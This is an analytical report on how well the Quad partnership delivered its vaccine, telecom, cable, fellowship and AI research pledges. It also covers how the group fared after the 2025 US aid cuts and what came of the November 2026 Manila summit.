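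The choice of vaccine also caused problems. The Diplomat's *The Disappointment of the Quad Vaccine Partnership* (2022) explained that US regulators restricted the Johnson & Johnson vaccine because it could cause blood clots, and that India refused to protect the company from lawsuits over side effects. Biological E stopped making it and focused on another vaccine, Corbevax. India used Corbevax at home, but the WHO did not approve it until January 2024, so those doses could not count towards the pledge.

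In February 2022, the Quad's ministers still expected a billion vaccine doses by the end of the year, although the first batch was not due until the first half of the year, NDTV reported. If production had started at the end of June, the factory would have had to make about 167 million doses a month.

India did keep a much smaller promise, to donate 500,000 doses to the region. In April 2022 it gave 325,000 to Cambodia, according to The Diplomat, and 200,000 to Thailand, according to a notice published by U.S. Indo-Pacific Command. The doses for Thailand were Covovax, which a different Indian company makes. The Diplomat reported that Cambodia had already received more than 40 million doses from China, through sales and donations.

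### Palau's network

In May 2023 the Quad promised to help Palau, a Pacific country of about 18,000 people, build an Open RAN mobile network. The White House said the US Trade and Development Agency would pay for the planning, but gave no total cost or completion date. The agency signed a grant agreement in Palau a month later and listed the grant as $870,000 in its tender notice. By September 2024 the four governments said they had pledged about $20 million, or roughly $1,100 per resident.

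Palau's state telecoms company, PNCC, had a $14.2 million grant from the US Treasury for the network but had spent only $21,000 of it by the end of 2024, the Marianas Business Journal reported. PNCC chose its suppliers in February 2026. The network is under construction and should be fully working by the end of March 2027, according to USTDA's *Palau Selects Trusted U.S. Digital Technology Providers*. That would be almost four years after the Quad's announcement.

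It is less clear how open the network will be. The Finnish company Nokia is supplying both the nationwide radio network and the central system that controls it, according to PNCC (2026). PNCC described its approach to Open RAN principles as "pragmatic". If Nokia's equipment follows the open standards, PNCC could replace part of it later, but for now Palau has a single radio supplier. In its announcement, USTDA named only the three American suppliers, which provide servers, customer software and network analysis.

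PNCC expects the network to reach Palau's whole population, including people on the remote Southwest Islands. It also designed the system so that other Pacific countries could share it and avoid some of the cost of building their own.

### Cables for every Pacific island country

At their Wilmington summit in September 2024, the Quad leaders said their countries' investments would help all Pacific island countries get a main undersea cable by the end of 2025. They had committed more than $140 million to Pacific cables since their previous summit. By May 2026, the deadline in the Australian Foreign Minister's fact sheet had become "by 2026".

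In both texts the governments promised to support the cables, which is easier than getting them into service. In the later text they said they had provided "tangible support" but did not list the countries with a working connection. In 2023 Nauru, Tuvalu and Tarawa, the capital of Kiribati, had no international cable. People in these places will be able to tell at the end of 2026 whether the promise came true. In Manila the leaders announced a new cable connectivity framework, according to The Hitavada's *QUAD announces new maritime drill; unveils major plans on AI, cyber security* (2026).

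### Fellowships and farm research

The infrastructure fellowships are for officials who plan, buy and manage projects such as roads and power lines. In May 2023 the Quad promised at least 1,800 fellowships, without a deadline. They range from scholarships and work exchanges to short executive courses. One early offering was a three-week legal course designed with Georgetown University.

The reported number of fellowships rose unevenly. The four countries had provided 720 by late July 2024, when they had already raised the target to more than 2,200, according to the Australian Foreign Minister's *Quad Foreign Ministers’ Meeting Joint Statement, Tokyo* (2024). At Wilmington 54 days later, the leaders claimed "well over 1,300". They had apparently provided at least 580 more in that time, after 720 in the first 14 months. A large group of short courses or a late report from one country could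 explain the jump, but the governments did not give a reason.

Jha reported that the total had passed 2,000 by October 2026, so the Quad has met its first target and may be close to the second. The total counts the places the Quad provided and does not measure whether an official in Samoa later negotiated a better contract.

AI-ENGAGE, which funds joint research on AI, robotics and sensors for farmers, is the earlier Quad pledge closest in subject to the AI pledge. The Quad announced it in May 2023 without naming a sum, then offered more than $7.5 million for research in September 2024. By May 2026 the partners had awarded over $6 million to six international projects. Researchers have not yet produced the promised tools for improving crop yields and controlling pests, so farmers have not benefited.

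### The results side by side

| Pledge | What the Quad promised | Deadline | Latest result | Source of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine production, March 2021 | At least 1 billion doses from Biological E | End of 2022 | Missed; the factory dropped the Johnson & Johnson vaccine | The Diplomat |
| Vaccine donations, September 2021 | More than 1.2 billion doses | None | Almost 800 million by the end of 2022 | PM Transcripts |
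| Palau network, May 2023 | A working network; about $20 million by 2024 | None at first | Under construction, due by March 2027 | PNCC |
| Pacific cables, September 2024 | Support for a cable to every country; over $140 million committed | End of 2025, later "by 2026" | Support provided; no list of connected countries | Australian Foreign Minister |
| Infrastructure fellowships, May 2023 | 1,800, later more than 2,200 | None | More than 2,000 by October 2026 | Jha |
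| AI-ENGAGE, May 2023 | Joint research; over $7.5 million offered in 2024 | None | Over $6 million awarded to six projects | Australian Foreign Minister |

### Why some pledges did better

Palau had two advantages. One American agency was responsible for the planning and one company in Palau could choose suppliers and sign contracts, so it was obvious whom to ask when the project moved slowly. Most of the money also came from funds that governments already had.

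No one was responsible for the Pacific cables as a whole. Australia opened a centre to advise governments, and Japan offered technical help in Nauru and Kiribati. The United States ran more than 1,300 training sessions for telecoms staff, and India commissioned a study of repair services. Each country could complete its own task even if Tuvalu still had no cable.

The vaccine plan had a lead financier, the US Development Finance Corporation. But a loan could not solve the main problems, which were India's own need for vaccines, one product's side effects and a dispute over legal liability. The Quad had also created a chokepoint by relying on one factory. The Diplomat argued that the other members should have expanded production at home when India stopped exporting, or switched to an Indian vaccine that the WHO had already approved.

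Deadlines seemed to make little difference. The Quad missed its deadline for vaccine production and moved its deadline for cables, while the fellowships passed their first target without a deadline. But the vaccine and cable projects were also harder than running courses, and six pledges are too few to separate the effect of a deadline from the difficulty of the work. The main benefit of the deadlines was that outsiders could see the delays, since a pledge without a deadline cannot be measured as late.

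Budgeted money seems to have mattered more. The science agencies behind AI-ENGAGE fund research every year, so they could add a joint competition. At Wilmington, the United States could only say it intended, "working with Congress", to spend another $3.4 million on cable training. All four governments also promised to seek funding for Quad projects through their own budgets, according to the Indian Prime Minister's Office (2024). The ministers gave a total for the AI pledge but named no lead agency, recipient, budget line or completion date.

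### How old money gets into a joint total

Suppose the United States already plans to spend $30 million on digital training, Australia and Japan plan $20 million each, and India plans $5 million. If they add $10 million of new projects, they can truthfully announce $85 million, but only $10 million of it would be new money for poorer countries.

For the Quad's vaccine pledge in March 2021, Australia offered $77 million for vaccines and their delivery, Japan offered $41 million in grants, and the United States offered at least $100 million, which it said it would draw from existing programmes. Almost half of the combined $218 million was therefore probably not new. Two days before the Quad's September summit, President Biden had raised America's own pledge to more than 1.1 billion vaccine doses, so the other three countries accounted for less than a tenth of the Quad's joint donation pledge.

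Palau's $20 million probably includes older money too. The Treasury grant came from a fund that Congress created in March 2021 as pandemic relief, two years before the Quad adopted the project. In August 2021 Washington also announced almost $2.7 million for Palau, to replace the central system of its mobile network and to pay for health monitoring, according to the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Interior Announces $2.6 Million to Replace Palau Mobile Telecommunications Network* (2021). If the Quad counted both grants in full, they would make up nearly $17 million of the $20 million.

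The governments have not published a breakdown, so this is an inference. In July 2024, however, the ministers listed "core network replacement" among the investments they had secured for Palau. In February 2026 the State Department was still using the $20 million figure and describing the money as "pledged", according to Island Times' *Quad supports first Open RAN deployment in Palau* (2026).

Coordination between governments can make existing money do more good. In 2021, Palau had American funds for its network but no finished plan for spending them. USTDA, with a contribution from Australia's Department of Home Affairs, paid for a study that helped PNCC set technical requirements and compare suppliers. The Quad may have made the project happen while adding only a few million dollars. But an official in Palau who read "$20 million" as new aid would have been badly misled.

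Governments could avoid the confusion by publishing three numbers for each project: money already approved, new money, and money paid out. For the Palau grant, the amount paid out by the end of 2024 was $21,000.

### The American aid cuts of 2025

On 20 January 2025 President Trump ordered a 90-day pause in foreign development aid. In March, Rubio said the administration was cancelling 83% of the programmes run by the US Agency for International Development (USAID). Because several American agencies funded Quad projects, the cuts affected some projects more than others.

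In February 2025, Palau was waiting to learn which of its American grants would survive, the Marianas Business Journal reported. Its network grant was still funding the project a year later. That money came from the Treasury and the Interior Department, which may have protected it from the worst of the cuts at USAID. Washington did pause another grant, $2.37 million that USTDA had approved for a study of a new hospital in Palau, but later released it, according to Island Times' *U.S. greenlights paused grant for new Palau hospital site*.

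Health work may have lost more. In September 2024 the United States alone pledged over $84.5 million to help 14 Indo-Pacific countries prevent and detect infectious disease, almost exactly what all four Quad countries together pledged for AI. In May 2026 the Quad valued its members' combined health training and equipment at just over $50 million. Quad pledges are hard to follow from one fact sheet to the next, and these two figures may cover different work, so they do not prove a cut of $34 million.

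Several Wilmington projects are missing from the May 2026 fact sheet, including a cancer programme and an Open RAN training academy in the Philippines, for which the United States and Japan had pledged $8 million. Some may continue under national names. The Trump administration wanted the Quad to concentrate on security and economics, so a project's absence could reflect a change of priorities as much as a shortage of money. There is also little public record of the semiconductor contingency network, another Wilmington promise.

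The lesson for the AI pledge mainly concerns the American share. A promise that relies on one government's aid budget can shrink after an election, and the Quad has no common fund to replace the lost money. Palau's experience suggests that recipients are safer when a signed grant already names them and more than one country is paying.

### Does the loose form help?

Supporters of the Quad's informal design say it lets members act separately and quickly, because they do not need to negotiate a treaty, staff a secretariat or wait for the slowest government. A country that lacks the money or interest for a project can stay out without blocking it.

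Disaster relief supports this view. After a landslide in Papua New Guinea in May 2024, the four countries together contributed over $5 million. Two weeks after Typhoon Yagi struck Vietnam that September, they were arranging more than $4 million in aid. In 2022 they had agreed on guidelines for such emergencies, but each could send money and supplies through its own agencies.

The vaccine donations also fit the argument, because members could give away doses they had bought elsewhere while production in Hyderabad stalled. The Lowy Institute's *Towards better vaccine diplomacy* reports that the United States alone delivered more than 90 million doses to the region in the earlier part of the campaign. Quad partners supplied over two million doses to Fiji, more than 80% of all it received, according to the Australian Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Quad delivery of vaccines to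 Fiji*. The Diplomat drew a harsher conclusion from the same pattern, that it is hard to see what the joint partnership added if every member did better alone.

A few governments have acted on cables when a larger institution could not. In 2021 a World Bank-led tender for a cable to Nauru, Kiribati and the Federated States of Micronesia collapsed after the United States raised security concerns about a Chinese bidder. That December, Australia, Japan and the United States agreed to finance the cable themselves. The three countries were already supporting a second cable for Palau, towards which the U.S. Department of the Interior had announced $7 million in July 2020. Neither project needed the Quad or India's participation, so they are better evidence for small coalitions in general than for the Quad.

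The Quad's loose structure works badly when one member's task depends on another's. American finance and Australian delivery plans did little to provide the billion doses while the Indian factory had no vaccine it could export. No official had the authority to move production elsewhere, and the ministers were still repeating the original target eleven months after they set it. Stratfor's *Takeaways Quad Summit* (2026) described a similar weakness after the New Delhi meeting in May, judging that the group faced strong constraints in turning its frameworks into working projects.

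A treaty would not necessarily have fixed this. India would probably have kept its vaccines during the 2021 wave even if it had signed one, and large international institutions can take years to build a network too. The Quad lacked a person or agency that could change the plan and report the results honestly. It could appoint one for each project and still remain informal.

Much of the likely AI work is more like disaster relief than vaccine production. Japan could train officials in Laos while Australia paid for language data in Papua New Guinea, and a delay in one project would not stop the other. Separate programmes are reasonable for such projects, but would be riskier for a shared computing centre that needed American chips, a Japanese loan and Indian software before anyone could use it.

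## What followed in Manila and Tokyo in November 2026

The four leaders met in Manila on 17 November 2026, seventeen days after their foreign ministers met in Atlanta. It was the first Quad leaders' summit since Wilmington in September 2024. Dasgupta noted in *‘The Quad isn’t out of the woods’* (2026) that it was the first President Trump had attended. It was also the first for Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister in October 2025. Narendra Modi of India and Anthony Albanese of Australia had attended the Wilmington summit.

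The leaders issued a joint statement of about 500 words, compared with several thousand for their Wilmington declaration. It has a general introduction and six short items. The table compares the statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Australia, with the plans that Jha and IANS reported from Atlanta.

| Subject | Atlanta, 31 October | Manila, 17 November | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted AI | More than $85 million, partly through the Quad SI Accelerator | Support for the Accelerator, without a sum | Repeated with less detail |
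| Business Leaders' Forum | A first forum | The same, in early 2027 | Gained a date |
| Maritime surveillance | A first joint exercise in 2027 | The same, with P-8 and P-3C aircraft | Repeated |
| Cables | Trusted undersea routes | Australian work on electricity cables; projects in the Indian Ocean | New elements |
| Cyber security | Advice on network security; action against scam centres | "Enhanced" cooperation on cyber incidents | New title, few details |
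| Terrorism | Not among the main plans | Condemnation, including of "cross-border terrorism" | Added |
| Critical minerals | $10 million from the US for recycling | No item | Left out |
| Chips, 5G and Fiji's ports | A search for chokepoints; planning work on the others | No item | Left out |
| Export credit agencies | A meeting in Tokyo on 18 November | No item | Left out |

Officials can continue the chip survey and the Fiji studies without a second endorsement, because the leaders did not cancel projects by leaving them out. But a project that only the ministers have approved has less protection from budget cuts.

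Each government got something it had wanted. For India it was the phrase "cross-border terrorism", which its officials use mainly about Pakistan. Australia got a mention of its cable work, and the United States got its name for AI into another joint text. Japan gained the most. In Atlanta its foreign ministry had named only Motegi as strongly opposing changes to the status quo by force or coercion, but in Manila all four leaders adopted that position. Reuters made it the main point of its report, *Quad leaders flag 'economic coercion', oppose unilateral actions undermining peace* (Mukherjee and Mehta, 2026). The Quad's ministers had used similar words in January 2025. The leaders did not name China, Taiwan or the South China Sea.

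### Trump on the AI money

Trump described the AI plans more boldly than the joint statement did. He said the four countries were launching an accelerator and spending more than $85 million, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump pushes AI with Quad leaders amid China rivalry* (2026). The ministers had only expressed an intention to provide the money. In their joint statement, the leaders affirmed the Accelerator's importance and said what it was "intended" to do. That wording does not show that the scheme has started work, and no leader can approve spending by the other three governments.

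EconoTimes noted the next day that the plan still had no country allocations, project list or delivery schedule. None had appeared by early December.

Trump also said he hoped the scheme would lead to AI "dominated by nations that share our values and our common interests". The ministers in Atlanta had spoken of a different aim, widening access. The two aims could conflict if, for example, a grant paid for Lao medical recordings and the health ministry used them to adapt a Chinese open-weight model on its own servers. More nurses would have access to AI, but American and Japanese suppliers would gain nothing. If American officials aimed for dominance, they would probably refuse that project or make the money conditional on using a different model.

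The other leaders put it differently in the remarks ChinaTechNews reported. Modi said the group aimed to provide "trusted solutions" for the region. Albanese was interested in AI's potential for growth and productivity, according to EconoTimes. Officials in Jakarta, who have long tried not to choose sides, would find either of these easier to accept than Trump's version.

### Minerals deals without a text

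Trump told the meeting that the four countries had reached new agreements on critical minerals, according to Open Magazine's *Trump announces 4 Quad initiatives in Manila* (2026), but ChinaTechNews reported that the group was still working on deals. Trump said the deals were meant to ensure that no member would be "vulnerable to coercion by any single foreign supplier", presumably a reference to China.

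The joint statement does not show which report was right. The leaders wrote only that they were "securing critical supply chains", without naming any mines, refineries, buyers or sums. EconoTimes pointed out that they gave no details of any agreement.

Trump may have been counting deals between pairs of members. In October 2025 he signed minerals frameworks with Albanese and, eight days later, with Takaichi. The Australian one came with a list of projects worth $8.5 billion. He may also have meant the Quad's own framework of May 2026. If he meant something newer, the first sign would probably be a company announcing a loan or a long-term sales contract, because listed mining companies have to tell their shareholders about deals of that size.

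### Patrol aircraft, cables and cyber security

The leaders welcomed an Indo-Pacific Maritime Surveillance Collaboration as a new initiative, although it appears to be the surveillance scheme their ministers had announced in New Delhi in May. Its first visible result should be the 2027 exercise. *China in mind, Quad raps bid to undermine regional peace* (Rana, 2026) described this as the four countries' first joint exercise with anti-submarine aircraft. The United States, India and Australia fly the P-8, a patrol aircraft based on a Boeing airliner, while Japan still flies the older P-3C. Crews can track ships by radar and listen for submarines with buoys dropped into the sea.

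The leaders said this would be the first time their patrol aircraft exercised together "in a Quad context". The four navies have trained together since 2020 in an annual exercise called Malabar, which has included patrol aircraft, but the governments treat Malabar as separate from the Quad. The change is therefore partly a matter of labeling, but India long resisted giving the Quad a military role, so accepting the label is a real concession.

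The Hitavada listed a cable connectivity framework among the summit's initiatives, but the leaders wrote of progress under their existing cable partnership, which dates from 2023. They also expanded Australia's part in it to cover electricity cables. Undersea power cables could let a country with little land, such as Singapore, import solar power for its data centres, though they cost far more than data cables. The Australian centre set up under the partnership mainly gives governments advice and training, so its new work is more likely to be on rules and planning than on construction. The leaders gave no budget for this work and did not name the Indian Ocean cable projects they welcomed.

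On cyber security, the leaders noted a rapid increase in the number and scale of incidents and announced enhanced cooperation. They did not say what the four governments would do differently, such as warn one another of attacks faster or help a Pacific government recover its data.

### The Business Leaders' Forum

The forum is now planned for early 2027 but has no city or host. It is meant to bring together business leaders, officials and policy experts from the four countries and to promote commercial deals. Trump predicted it would take their economic cooperation to "entirely new heights", Open Magazine reported.

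The Quad has tried to involve investors before. In 2023 the leaders welcomed the Quad Investors Network, which, according to the White House, planned to make it easier for technology companies to raise capital, with help from an advisory board of business leaders. The leaders did not explain in Manila how the forum would relate to the network.

For AI, the forum could be most useful in helping companies assemble packages that none could supply alone. An Indian company that sells hospital software might find an American cloud provider and a Japanese trading house with customers in Vietnam. But the leaders described a meeting of people from Quad countries. If no buyers from Southeast Asia or the Pacific attend, the companies would be making plans without hearing what those customers need.

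### The export credit meeting in Tokyo

The four countries' export credit agencies were due to meet in Tokyo on 18 November, the day after the summit. The leaders did not mention the meeting in their statement, and it remains unclear whether it took place as planned or what the agencies decided.

The agencies involved are mostly older and much larger than any Quad scheme. The United States has EXIM, and Australia has Export Finance Australia. Japan divides the work between a lender, the Japan Bank for International Cooperation (JBIC), and an insurer, NEXI, and India does the same with India Exim Bank and ECGC. In May 2023, the Quad leaders proposed a memorandum between the agencies to promote trade and fund projects that make it easier, and the agencies have cooperated under one since 2024.

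They could finance some AI projects. For example, an Indonesian company planning a data centre near Jakarta might import $60 million of American servers and $20 million of Japanese cooling and power equipment. These figures and the 6% interest rate are assumptions.

1. The company pays 15% of the price, or $12 million, in advance. Australia, Japan and the United States follow an OECD agreement that requires at least this much; India is not part of it.
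2. EXIM lends or guarantees $51 million for the American equipment, and a Japanese agency covers $17 million for the rest.
3. The company repays the $68 million in five equal yearly instalments of $13.6 million, plus interest. Its first payment is about $17.7 million.

The American part alone would equal 60% of the Quad's AI pledge. But the company has to earn enough from its customers to repay the money within about five years, before the chips are out of date. It would also need an American export licence for advanced chips under the November 2026 rule. If the Commerce Department refused the licence, the company would have no use for the loan, even if EXIM approved it.

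The agencies have already financed digital networks in the Pacific. In 2022 the Australian company Telstra bought Digicel Pacific, which runs mobile networks in Papua New Guinea, Fiji, Tonga and three other countries, for about $1.6 billion. The Australian government provided $1.33 billion of this through Export Finance Australia, after press reports that a Chinese company might buy the business. JBIC and an American agency later supported part of the financing. The purchase achieved its main purpose of keeping the networks out of Chinese ownership, but did not by itself connect any new villages.

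This kind of finance suits projects with paying customers. It would do little for the nurses' tool in Laos, because a collection of Lao medical recordings earns no money to repay a loan. The agencies also exist to help their own countries' exporters. EXIM's terms depended on how much of the equipment was American, even if an operator could buy reliable equipment for less elsewhere.

If the agencies do cooperate, their most useful step might be to share one assessment of each project. A borrower may now have to answer four sets of questions about the same building and customers. One agency could check the site, power supply and business plan, and the others could rely on its work while each government kept control of its own money.

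### Whether the Quad has recovered

Indian officials were the most positive about the summit. Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri argued that its results showed the breadth of the Quad's agenda and would bring people in the region "tangible public goods", according to IANS's *Outcomes of Manila summit demonstrate breadth of Quad agenda* (2026). Open Magazine also saw an effort to make the partnership more practical. Misri had prepared the meeting as India's sherpa, so he had reason to praise it, but his view has some support. A year earlier, an Australian analyst had nearly dismissed the Quad. Since then its foreign ministers have met in New Delhi, Manila and Atlanta, its leaders have held a summit, and the four governments have planned an exercise and a forum for 2027.

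Dasgupta was more doubtful, writing that China, trade tensions and the group's own future were still problems for the leaders. Modi's relations with Trump have been difficult since the tariff dispute of 2025. India had been due to host this summit, and the leaders did not announce a host or date for the next one.

The timing also encouraged doubts about what Washington wanted. Trump was on a three-day Asian trip seeking diplomatic and trade successes, according to AP's *Trump begins Asia trip ahead of high-stakes talks with Xi and Putin* (2026). ABC News reported in *Trump poses with leaders of Australia, Japan, India as Quad meetings begin* (2026) that the Quad meeting was his first official event in Manila and that he was due to meet Xi and Vladimir Putin together later that week. Wong (2026), in *Trump turns brief Manila stop into pre-Shenzhen leverage haul*, saw the visit mainly as a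 way to gain bargaining power for those talks. A former US official made a milder version of the point in The Star's *Trump meets regional allies in Manila ahead of China visit* (2026), expecting the Quad meeting to send a signal before the talks.

Washington can use its Quad partners as leverage and still value them. Japan and India have less certainty about what it will accept in return for easing its own quarrel with Beijing. The minerals truce eases China's restrictions on the United States but leaves those on Japan in place, and a president who wants a quick deal could accept similar terms again. On the evidence so far, the Quad has resumed its meetings and restored its list of projects, but Australia, India and Japan cannot yet count on a shared policy with Washington towards China.

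### Reactions in China and Southeast Asia

On the day of the summit, China's foreign ministry aimed its complaint about "economic coercion" at the new American chip rule. Beijing had reason to be restrained because Xi was about to host Trump in Shenzhen and the Quad leaders had not named China. Indian newspapers were less cautious. The Hitavada said the leaders' words about force and coercion were widely seen as a clear message to Beijing.

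In Manila, protesters were angrier about Pax Silica than about the Quad. CNA's *Trump arrives in Manila for Quad talks ahead of China visit* (2026) reported that they had been gathering for five days when Trump arrived, burning effigies of him and calling for an end to the war in the Middle East and to Pax Silica. The Irish Times' *Trump arrives to protests in the Philippines* (2026) reported that he had come partly to win support for the Pax Silica coalition.

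The protests are a useful correction to the 2025 survey in which Philippine officials, academics and business people strongly preferred the United States to China. Those respondents may feel differently from people living near a new data centre or mineral plant. But the protesters had several grievances, and the size of the protests does not measure what most Filipinos think.

Southeast Asian governments had more immediate business with Washington than the Quad's plans. Thailand signed a trade statement with Trump that day and expected to complete the deal within weeks, ABC News reported. The deal would remove Thai tariffs on American exports, according to The Star. Singapore had gone further on AI supply chains two days earlier, when it was the only ASEAN member to sign the San Francisco Declaration. Neither step amounts to approval of the Quad. The Quad's leaders repeated their support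 for ASEAN's central place in the region but did not give ASEAN a role in running the Accelerator or choosing its projects.
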